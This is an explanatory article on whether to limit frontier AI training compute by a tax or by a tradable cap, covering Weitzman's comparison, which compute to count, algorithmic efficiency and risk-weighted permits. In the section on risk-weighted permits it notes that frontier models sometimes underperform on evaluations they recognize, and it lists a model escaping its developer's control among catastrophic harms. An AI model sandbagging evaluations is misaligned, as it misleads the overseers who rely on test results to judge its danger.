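# Prices versus quantities in capping frontier AI training compute

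## What it means to limit training compute by price or by quantity

"Prices versus quantities" is a problem in the economics of regulation. A government that wants less of a harmful activity can charge for it and let people decide how much to do, or it can fix the amount and accept whatever cost results. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in 1974 and found that the better choice depends on how steeply the harm from each additional unit rises and how steeply its value falls. Economists have since applied his comparison mostly to pollution.

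Governments face the same choice between setting a price and limiting a quantity for the computing power used to train the most capable AI models, which some researchers and developers want restrained because they fear a catastrophe. Governments could also combine the two by capping the total, letting developers trade the right to use it, and keeping the price of that right within bounds. It is hard to decide whether the regulator should enforce the upper bound by selling extra rights when the price gets too high, because this would let developers exceed the cap even though the damage may rise steeply beyond it.

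### Training compute

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed, but a limit on training compute applies to the total. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

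Training runs have grown very fast. OpenAI reported about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, more than a thousand times the GPT-3 figure. The Grok 4 figure is an outside estimate and more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to the largest run of late 2026. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, and a regulator who wanted firm numbers for closed models would probably have to compel developers to disclose them.

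Compute is one of three technical inputs to a model, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators would target compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power, so an inspector can find it. A government can also keep chips away from a user and measure what they do, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making them. General performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. Danger is less closely tied to compute, because some specialized models with dangerous abilities need little of it, as Sastry and colleagues concede.

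### Why developers may use too much

A developer choosing the size of a training run weighs what the model will earn against the cost of chips, electricity and staff. If the model later helps someone make a biological weapon, or escapes its developer's control, most of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call this an external harm. Hsu's *Prices versus quantities*, a chapter in an encyclopedia of environmental law, describes it as the gap between the private and the public cost of an action. The developer would also suffer in a large enough disaster, but it counts only its own share of the loss and keeps all of the profit.

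In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the harms an AI tax might address, Faivre and Cen (2026) include catastrophic risk. They argue that firms capture the gains of frontier development but don't factor this risk into decisions about scaling and release. They also admit that any estimate of the risk is speculative, though setting either a charge or a cap requires one.

### A tax, a cap and a market in allowances

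In this invented example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, two developers, A and B, are considering five training runs of the same size. The harm to others depends only on how many runs go ahead.

| Runs under way | Developer of the added run | Value of that run to its developer ($ billion) | Expected harm it adds for others ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 8 | 3 |
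| 3 | A | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 9 |

The third column gives the marginal value of compute, which is what one more unit is worth to developers and therefore the value lost by forbidding it. The fourth gives the marginal damage, the expected harm to others from one more unit. With no limit, all five runs go ahead, since each is worth something to its owner. They bring $30 billion in value and $25 billion in expected harm, a net gain to society of $5 billion. If developers stopped after three runs, the value would be $24 billion and the expected harm $9 billion, a net gain of $15 billion.

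A compute tax charges developers for each unit of training compute but doesn't limit how much they use. At a tax of $5 billion a run, developer A goes ahead with its three runs and developer B drops both of its runs. The regulator doesn't need to know which developer has the better projects.

A cap is a legal maximum on either each training run, which limits the largest model but not the total, or all training in a period, as here. Suppose the regulator caps the total at three runs and allots two to A and one to B. B then trains a model worth $4 billion, while A forgoes one worth $6 billion. The harm is still $9 billion, but the value falls to $22 billion.

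Trading allowances fixes that. An allowance is a tradable right to use one unit of training compute under a total cap, and here one unit is one run. B gains more by selling its allowance to A for anything between $4 billion and $6 billion than by using it. The three most valuable runs go ahead, as under the tax, and the allowance price settles around the tax rate. If the regulator auctions the allowances, the treasury collects about as much as it would from the tax. If the regulator gives them away, developers keep that money and train the same models.

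So a regulator who knows both columns can pick either instrument and get the same result. Hsu argues that pollution taxes and tradable permits differ little in theory when there are no uncertainty or enforcement problems. Both put a price on the last unit, steer the activity to whoever values it most, and leave the government only one number to choose.

The tax and the cap lead to different results when the regulator has to set them before knowing what compute is worth. If every run turns out to be worth $2 billion more than expected, the fourth run is worth $6 billion, so it goes ahead under the $5 billion tax and adds $7 billion of harm. The cap holds training to three runs while the allowance price rises, and does better by $1 billion. If every run is instead worth $2 billion less than expected, the tax cuts training to two runs, which is right because the third is worth $4 billion and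 adds $5 billion of harm. The cap allows the third run, so the tax does better by $1 billion. These differences are equal only because value falls by $2 billion with each additional run and harm rises by the same amount. If harm rose faster, the cap would have the advantage, as Weitzman's result implies.

If the regulator is wrong only about the harm, a price and a quantity limit do equally badly. Developers respond to the charge and to what they expect to gain from a run, so if every run proves twice as dangerous as the regulator believed, three runs still go ahead under either instrument.

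Pollution markets had such a surprise during the financial crisis. Hsu recounts that emissions in the European Union fell by 7.2 percent. In nine northeastern US states that run a joint market in carbon allowances, the auction price dropped 30 percent between June and September 2009. The cap then gave power companies little reason to cut emissions further, whereas a tax would have kept charging them the same amount per ton. Demand for training compute has so far mostly been higher than people expected, and in that case a fixed tax lets the amount of compute keep rising.

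### Where policy stands at the end of 2026

Existing laws use FLOP thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies its frontier rules above 10^26 FLOP. Neither law caps training compute, so a developer that meets these duties may train as large a model as it can pay for.

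The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law and that policy under President Trump rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. The bills in circulation target particular models or firms. Anthropic has drafted one that would let the government ask a judge to block a model posing an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it imposes duties only on developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The rival FRONTIER Act in the House would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington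 block?*.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a jurisdiction. A compute limit would be one way to do that.

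On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists risk assessments before training, independent testing, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. The list includes neither a charge on compute nor a limit on total compute. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. This voluntary delay postpones the use of compute without reducing it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban superintelligent AI.

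*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, and that Amodei himself conceded a verifiable US–China limit might be out of reach. The administration's closest policy to rationing is aimed abroad. In November it issued new rules on remote access to advanced American chips to make it harder for China to train its best models on them, according to WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Such rules restrict who may use the chips but don't cap the amount of compute anyone may use.

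### Taxes that raise money and taxes that reduce danger

Tax bills are further along, but unlike the price instrument in the example above, none of them charges for training compute. Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has released a draft excise tax on the gross receipts of data centers. Senator Ruben Gallego proposes a 10 percent tax on the same base. A House bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would tax the electricity that data centers use. *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes proposals that would tax revenue or withdraw incentives. The firm thinks it unlikely that any of them will pass as a standalone law.

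They also have a different purpose, which is to raise revenue. The white paper behind Wyden's draft, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), suggests a low single-digit rate and says the tax will not end data center development. That suits a revenue tax, which collects nothing if the activity stops. In the invented example, a tax of 3 percent of each run's value would collect $0.9 billion but stop none of the five runs, leaving all $25 billion of expected harm.

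Faivre and Cen say a tax can aim to correct harmful activity, redistribute its gains and costs, or pay for oversight. A corrective tax, unlike the other two, needs a rate close to the marginal damage and has to fall on something the developer can cut back. They favor charging upstream, close to the activity, when the harm comes from production and is hard to reverse, and give training a large model as an example. Yet for the catastrophic risks of large models they suggest taxes on excess profits, which they acknowledge do not price any particular harm at the margin. Such a tax might pay for inspectors, but it would give a developer little reason to make the next run smaller.

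The best-known economic case against a compute tax is about raising revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could fund themselves if AI displaced most human labor. They distinguish taxes on stocks, such as chips and data centers, from taxes on flows, such as the AI services that people buy. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax final use while humans remain the main consumers, because taxing hardware discourages investment. They would reserve compute taxes for a later economy in which autonomous AI systems use much of the output themselves. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make a related case for token taxes, which are surcharges on the use of a finished model at the point of sale and so do not apply directly to training.

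Brookings' *Future tax policy*, a short version of the Korinek and Lockwood argument, compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* uses the comparison against people who want to slow AI down. The comparison does not support that use, because a footnote in the longer paper limits the analysis to raising revenue and sets aside taxes meant to make developers bear the cost of existential risk. The same paper lists taxing negative externalities among the accepted lessons of public finance.

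The economist Brian Albrecht objects more broadly to taxing compute in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He argues that compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else, so a tax on it raises costs for everything that depends on it. Compute is also capital, which should not be taxed under standard theory. He grants that a tax would slow automation, and he accepts that a corrective tax should equal the marginal external damage, but he is unsure whether the right tax is positive or negative. Firms learn from one another's training runs, and a technology with so many uses benefits people who never pay for it, so the right policy might even be a subsidy. He does not press this argument, because he distrusts arguments from external effects in either direction.

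That doubt is fair where the expected harm is small. It is much weaker if another training run adds even a modest chance of a catastrophe, because learning spillovers are unlikely to be worth nearly as much as avoiding that risk. The dispute is then about how large the risk is, which tax theory cannot settle.

Two of Albrecht's practical objections apply even if the risk is large. Training can move to Canada or the Gulf states if only the United States taxes it, and the statute has to define compute. He warns that a narrow definition would encourage firms to relabel their work, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Faivre and Cen, who are friendlier to AI taxes, call training-compute thresholds brittle for much the same reason, since firms restructure to avoid the cutoff. A cap has the same problem, because a regulator has to specify which operations count before it can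 ration or tax them.

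## Choosing which compute to count

Which compute a cap should count depends on which compute creates the danger. A regulator could count all training compute in a year, the compute in the largest single run, all the compute that went into one model, or all the compute a company uses for research. Each option tracks a different harm and leaves developers a different way around the limit.

### Four candidate quantities

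A yearly limit on the total training compute of all developers suits dangers that grow with the number of projects under way. If each large project carries its own small chance of an accident or theft, ten projects are riskier than one. The most obvious way for a developer to evade the limit is to leave a training run undeclared. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists ways to find such runs. Regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters, make cloud providers identify their biggest customers, protect whistleblowers, and look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Unusually good performance would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove evasion, since a better algorithm could also explain it.

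A limit on the largest single run suits dangers that come from the most capable model. A developer can evade it by stopping a run just below the limit, declaring the model finished, and starting a "new" run from the same weights. Erben and colleagues would require two estimates of every model's training compute, one based on the chips and how long they ran, and the other on the model's size and design. A developer that hides a stage of training would then have to falsify both estimates consistently.

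Cumulative compute closes this loophole by counting everything that went into a model, whichever run it came from. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative compute. Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights of a deployed model. It is harder to decide whether to count the compute of other models that helped. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT and kept 97 percent of its capabilities. A regulator that ignored BERT's compute would count only about 3 percent as much compute for a model that is nearly as capable. Training is also becoming harder to separate from inference, which means running a finished model, because developers increasingly train models on answers that other models generate.

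Even if the law defines final training runs carefully, a limit on them misses most of the experiments that come before. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of computing operations, because chips are idle more often during experiments.

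Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, assumes that research compute is about ten times the compute of final runs and wants to cap it for each company, with a tax below the cap and a single-run limit as a backstop. Research compute tracks the harm from a company discovering better methods quickly, which matters most if AI systems begin to automate the research. A company could respond by splitting into several, each with its own cap, so the regulator would have to add up the compute of related companies. It could identify them by their common owners, shared staff and shared model weights.

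A company could also relabel research as inference. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting inference from all the compute a company owns and comparing the remainder with its declared research. This catches a company that only underreports research, but not one that also inflates its inference figure by the same amount. To detect that inflation, the regulator would have to compare the claimed inference with the traffic customers pay for. A company's internal use of its own models would still be hard to classify.

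### What trade does to the largest run

Suppose a regulator caps the year's training compute at 100 units and gives ten developers 10 allowances each. Before any trade, no developer can train a model with more than 10 units. One developer then buys 50 allowances from the others and uses all 60 on a single training run, leaving 40 for everyone else. This is legal because the total is still 100 units and every unit is covered by an allowance.

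If the harm depends on total compute, this trade does no damage and moves compute to whoever values it most. But suppose there is a danger threshold of 30 units, above which a single run could cause a catastrophe. The trade has then produced a run of 60 units, where previously no run exceeded 10.

A cap on total training compute doesn't limit the size of any single run, and one large run is likely to use much of the total. Allowances go to the highest bidder, which may well be the developer planning the largest run, because a model that beats all its rivals can be worth more than several that don't. Tightening the cap raises the allowance price, but that may drive out small projects first. A compute tax doesn't limit the size of a run either, since a developer that pays it can make a run as large as it likes.

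A danger that depends on the largest run therefore needs its own limit, which no developer can pay to exceed. With a limit of 25 units per model, the developer in the example may still collect 60 allowances, but it has to spread them over at least three models. The limit must apply to each model's cumulative compute, or the developer would use all three runs to train the same weights. It can't replace the total cap, because on its own it allows any number of 25-unit models. It also blocks a 40-unit run that would be both safe and very valuable, however much the developer would pay.

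### Leaders and followers

Even with both limits in place, every unit of compute has the same price in an allowance market. Calero objects that a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever someone emits it, but a FLOP of frontier research is not interchangeable with a FLOP at a startup.

The difference should be greatest for the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, because nobody has had much chance to prepare defenses and rivals can learn what works from the leader's success. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the cost is exploration, such a rival could replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. By then society may have adapted. Erben and colleagues note that a model may stop being risky because other models help defend against it.

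Suppose, again with invented figures, that one more unit of compute causes $9 million of expected harm at the leading developer and $3 million at a follower. Under a uniform tax of $6 million per unit, the leader would still use a unit worth $7 million to it, at a net loss to society of $2 million. The follower would not use a unit worth $5 million to it, so society would forgo a net gain of $2 million. An allowance market would have the same two problems if allowances traded at $6 million.

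The objection is strong for capabilities that society can learn to defend against. It is weaker for capabilities such as practical help in making a pandemic pathogen, which stay dangerous in anyone's hands, and each new developer is another place from which the model could leak. Calero also observes that company-level caps bind only the leaders and let more followers catch up, which is worse for some risks. A discount for followers would speed this up, and it would require the regulator to know who is ahead before the training run that settles the question.

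### Effective compute

A limit in FLOP loosens over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. Researchers describe this with effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If developers can match last year's best model with a third of the operations, a run of 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP last year. The gain comes from both better algorithms and better training data.

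*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. It rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10. A cap that holds FLOP constant cancels the growth from hardware and investment but leaves the threefold gain from algorithms.

That factor of 3 is very uncertain. It goes back to a 2024 paper by a team led by Anson Ho, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

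Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about 6-fold a year. They combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a constant recipe, they measured how much capability rises with compute, and they attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to efficiency. The estimate depends heavily on which family they use for that measurement, ranging from no gain to 50-fold a year.

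The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, including the refinement that follows the main training phase. The median gain is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The author expected a gain of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

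Suppose a regulator limits each model to 10^26 FLOP and never changes the limit. The table shows the effective compute this limit permits, measured relative to the algorithms available when it took effect.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Permitted at the start (FLOP) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 6-fold | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
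| 16-fold | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^28 |
| 60-fold | 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^29 |

Over two years, a fixed limit permits a ninefold increase at the lowest rate and a 3,600-fold increase at the highest. The higher figure exceeds the growth in raw compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the limit by the same factor, so any rule for lowering it is subject to the same uncertainty.

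The upper figures probably overstate what a developer at the limit could achieve. They measure how little compute later developers need to match a capability level that someone has already reached. Those developers sometimes train on the output of stronger models, but if the limit binds everyone, there is no stronger model to learn from. A commenter on the full post also thought the method overestimates catch-up progress.

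Some past efficiency gains came from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of about 8-fold at performance levels that a modern design reaches with 10^15 FLOP, whereas earlier work had implied 22,000-fold over a decade. The results differ mainly because the most important innovations, above all the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more in large runs. Drawing on retraining experiments of this kind, Tadepalli puts the gain that does not depend on scale at only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 9 percent a year. Efficiency might therefore improve much more slowly than threefold a year if a limit freezes the size of runs. But a new design could bring a large gain at the permitted size, and the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the limit in the table.

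Judging by recent models, the gains at a given amount of training compute appear to be large. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Yet it scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference of roughly a year's progress at the frontier. Epoch AI's low-confidence best guess for all training is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. A regulator should expect a fixed limit to become much less effective within two years, but can't count on any particular rate. These gains are also the best reason to count research compute, since Calero argues that most algorithmic progress comes from experiments that a limit on final runs doesn't cover.

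### Permits weighted by risk

Effective compute adjusts for what a developer can do with its operations, but not for how careful the developer is. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes an allowance market that also adjusts for care. The regulator uses compute thresholds and related signals of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, and caps the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers obtain permits and can trade them. Independent evaluations inform a multiplier that sets how many permits each unit of compute requires.

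A 20-unit run needs 16 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 30 with a multiplier of 1.5. A developer can therefore spend less on permits by improving its safeguards as well as by training less. Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties instead of monitoring every run in real time.

With the multiplier, the cap no longer fixes the total amount of compute. If evaluators gave every developer a multiplier of 0.8, a cap of 100 permits would allow 125 units of compute. That is the intended result if the safeguards reduce the harm per unit by a fifth, but if the evaluators are too generous, both compute and expected harm will be higher than the regulator planned.

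Generous scores are hard to avoid because a developer needs its permits before the run, when there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues make a similar point about early notification to the EU, saying that what a developer can report before training may be of limited value for assessing risk. The multiplier would have to be based on the developer's security, its safeguards and its previous model, so it would be least reliable for a run that goes far beyond the previous one. Even tests of a finished model can mislead. There is evidence that frontier models sometimes underperform on evaluations they recognize, so weak results on a test of dangerous capabilities could lead to an undeserved discount.

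Christoph admits that "compute is not harm" and that developers may fragment their workloads to stay below the high-stakes threshold. His permits also do nothing about the buyer who gathers 60 units for one run, unless the multiplier rises with the size of the run.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the same banking rules, which require a bank to hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. A model with half the autonomy of the most autonomous system so far, and a fifth of the widest reach, would score a tenth of its compute. An isolated model would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for the reach factor once a model passes a capability threshold.

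The score determines how much isolation, testing and auditing a model needs, and Mehta does not propose trading it. It would make a poor unit for allowances because both factors are measured relative to the current frontier. When a more autonomous system appears, the scores of all other systems fall, even though those systems are as dangerous as before.

### When dearer compute lowers safety

Raising the price of compute to reduce danger could instead increase it, because developers also use compute to make models safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models when this would happen. In the model, developers compete for a prize. Each buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while safety raises the odds of avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone. Better performance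 may also make safety harder to achieve.

The result depends on elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of safety with respect to safety compute is α, the elasticity of performance with respect to performance compute is β, and safety falls by θ percent when performance rises by 1 percent. If developers use 1 percent more compute for both safety and performance, the additional safety work raises safety by about α percent, and the additional performance lowers it by about θβ percent. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θβ is greater than α, and more likely if θβ is smaller.

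Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with α and β both equal to 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1. If θ is 2, doubling all compute cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29 percent, so a tax that makes everyone use less compute improves safety. If θ is 0.5, doubling all compute raises those odds by about 19 percent, so the same tax makes a disaster more likely. A cap with tradable allowances changes safety in the same direction as the tax, because it also makes compute more expensive.

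This pattern is robust in a simple model, but it is not a theorem, because Jensen and colleagues only checked it numerically at many parameter values. The developers in their model also cannot leave the race, whereas in practice a high enough price would drive some out. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance scales with it. For the catastrophic risks that motivate a cap, the favorable case seems more likely. If a modest gain in performance can push a model past a danger threshold, safety falls steeply as performance rises, so θ is large.

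In the model, giving one developer a small discount on compute can lower safety, while a discount so large that its rivals can hardly compete brings the chance of a disaster close to zero. Free allowances would not act as a discount if the developer could sell them, because it would give up the market price of each one it used.

If safety work does respond strongly to compute, the regulator could leave the compute it uses out of the count, making safety research cheaper relative to performance research. Developers would then have a reason to relabel performance research as safety research. Auditors would have to tell the two apart, although both run on the same chips and often use the same methods.

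## Comparing a single tax with a single cap

Once a regulator has decided what to count, it can set one tax rate or one cap for the coming year, which it must then keep until the next revision. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman thought that most economists in 1974 leaned towards prices without good reason. A regulator needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity.

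Weitzman compared only a single tax and a single cap because a single number is easy to announce and understand. He accepted that a more complicated instrument, such as a tax with two rates, could do better than either.

### Deriving the result

Weitzman's model is about producing a good, such as clean air. Here the good is compute that developers refrain from using. The cost is the value they give up by not using it, and the benefit is the harm that others avoid.

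Let Q be the amount of compute at which the regulator expects marginal value to equal marginal damage, and let P be the dollar amount of each at that point. Both curves are straight lines, so for any amount of compute q:

marginal value = P + z − v(q − Q)

marginal damage = P + d(q − Q)

Each unit of compute is worth v less than the one before it and does d more harm, so v and d are the slopes of the value and harm lines. The shock z moves the whole value line up or down. Developers see the shock before they decide how much compute to use. The regulator knows only the shock's mean, which is zero, and its variance, S.

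The best cap is Q and the best tax is P. Under the cap, developers use Q whatever the shock z, and the allowance price moves to P + z. Under the tax, they use compute up to the point where its marginal value equals P, which is Q + z/v. Compute therefore differs from the cap by z/v, above it after a positive shock and below it after a negative one.

Which instrument does better depends on what those z/v units are worth to society. After a positive shock, the first extra unit is worth P + z and does P of harm, for a net gain of z. Each further unit is worth v less and does d more harm, so the net gain on the last one is −dz/v. The average over all of them is z(v − d)/(2v). Multiplying this by the z/v units gives z²(v − d)/(2v²), and a negative shock leads to the same expression. Since z² averages S, the comparative advantage of prices is

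S(v − d)/(2v²)

Its sign depends only on the two slopes. The tax is better when marginal value falls faster than marginal damage rises (v greater than d), and the cap is better when marginal damage is the steeper of the two. The variance S affects only the size of the advantage. If S were zero, the regulator would know the value of compute and the two instruments would do equally well. The v² is in the denominator because, under a tax, even a modest shock changes the amount of compute a great deal when v is small.

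Neither instrument produces the ideal response to the shock. Ideally, developers would change their compute by z/(v + d), which would make marginal value equal marginal damage again. Under the tax they change it by z/v, which is always too much, and under the cap they don't change it at all.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the best cap is 100 units of compute and the best tax is $50 million a unit. Marginal value falls by $1 million with each additional unit, so v is $1 million. The shock is +$20 million or −$20 million with equal probability, so its standard deviation is $20 million. Any other distribution with the same variance would give the same average result.

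Under the tax, developers use 120 units after the good shock and 80 after the bad one. Under the cap, they use 100 units either way, and an allowance costs $70 million after the good shock and $30 million after the bad one. The table compares a gently rising damage curve with a steep one.

| | Damage rises gently (d = $0.25 million) | Damage rises steeply (d = $4 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal change in compute | 16 units | 4 units |
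| Change under the tax | 20 units | 20 units |
| Change under the cap | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss under the tax, compared with the ideal | $10 million | $640 million |
| Expected loss under the cap, compared with the ideal | $160 million | $40 million |
| Comparative advantage of prices | +$150 million | −$600 million |

The 20 extra units that the tax allows after a good shock are worth $1,200 million. They do $1,050 million of harm if damage rises gently and $1,800 million if it rises steeply.

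Either a tax or a cap is much better than no limit. Without one, developers in the example would use 150 units on average, where another unit is worth nothing to them. With gentle damage, the cap improves on this by about $1.4 billion and the tax by about $1.6 billion. With steep damage, the cap improves on it by about $6.9 billion and the tax by about $6.3 billion. Choosing the worse instrument gives up roughly a tenth of the possible gain, so a long dispute over which to adopt could easily cost more than adopting the worse one.

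The steep case also shows a limitation of using straight lines. Marginal damage falls to zero at 87.5 units and turns negative below that, implying that using less compute causes harm. If marginal damage is set to zero there instead, the cap still beats the tax by more than $500 million. Weitzman defended straight lines as good approximations near Q when shocks are small. Shocks to the value of training compute may well be large, so the formula is more reliable for ranking the instruments than for estimating dollar amounts.

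The comparison also assumes that developers can trade allowances. Weitzman showed that fixed quotas for each producer do worse the more independent the producers' shocks are, because production can't shift under a quota to whoever turns out to value it most. Suppose five equal developers in the invented example each face an independent shock with a standard deviation of $20 million. With steep damage, the tax now beats fixed quotas by $40 million, but a cap with trading beats the tax by $120 million. Frontier developers buy similar chips and learn from the same research, so their shocks are probably correlated and trading would add less than it does in this example.

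### Rescue flights and ball bearings

Weitzman's clearest case for setting a quantity is a footnote about an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and military branches to supply the planes is inefficient, because a flight costs some of them much more than others. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes but leave their number uncertain, and too few would mean disaster. Weitzman concludes that the order is undoubtedly better, despite its inefficiency.

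The second half of the article describes the general case, in which benefits are "almost kinked" at the best level of output. For example, a little more pollution can make a river unfit for swimming, and a defense can be just strong enough to stop an attack. At a large manufacturer, a shortage of one specialized ball bearing leaves machines and materials idle all along the production line, while a surplus just sits in storage. The damage from training compute would have the same kind of kink if there were a danger threshold.

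Weitzman also noticed that the loss from wrongly choosing a tax grows without limit as damage gets steeper, whereas the loss from wrongly choosing a cap is largest when damage is completely flat. In the invented example, the largest loss from a cap is $200 million, but if d were $10 million, the tax would do $1.8 billion worse than the cap. He therefore expected planners who are unsure of the slopes to prefer quantities in many cases, as the more conservative choice. The argument is weaker when v is close to zero, because a cap can then also be very costly if damage is even flatter.

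### When the harm is uncertain too

The formula has no term for uncertainty about damage, because developers don't respond to harm that falls on others. If marginal damage is $30 million a unit higher than the regulator believed, the extra harm averages $3 billion under either the cap or the tax. Adar and Griffin reached the same result for taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (1976).

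This changes if damage tends to be high when value is high. The tax then allows extra compute at exactly the times when each unit is more dangerous. If w is the shock to marginal damage, the extra z/v units each do w more harm, for a total of zw/v. The average of zw is the covariance of the two shocks, so the comparative advantage of prices becomes

S(v − d)/(2v²) − covariance/v

Weitzman gave an equivalent formula in a footnote, but environmental economists mostly kept treating uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant until Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, showed that correlation between uncertain costs and benefits can reverse the choice between a tax and a cap.

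If the damage shock in the invented example also has a standard deviation of $20 million, and its correlation with the value shock is 0.5, the covariance term is 0.5 × 20 × 20, or $200 million. With gentle damage, the tax's $150 million advantage becomes a $50 million disadvantage, and any correlation above 0.375 would favor the cap. If the damage shock had a standard deviation of $80 million, a correlation of 0.1 would be enough to favor the cap. The larger spread may be more realistic, since estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely.

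Correlation can matter even when marginal damage is constant. With d at zero, the tax in the example beats the cap by $200 million, but a correlation of 0.5 erases that advantage. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, proves that constant marginal damage does not guarantee that a tax is best under correlated uncertainty. When marginal damage rises steeply, the cap would stay $200 million ahead even with a perfect negative correlation. Stavins likewise considered it plausible that correlation would switch the better choice from a tax to a cap, and less likely that it would do the opposite.

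For training compute, a positive correlation seems more likely than not. For example, a discovery that lets models plan over longer periods would make them more useful to customers and also harder to contain. It would therefore increase both developers' demand for compute and the risk that the regulator should worry about.

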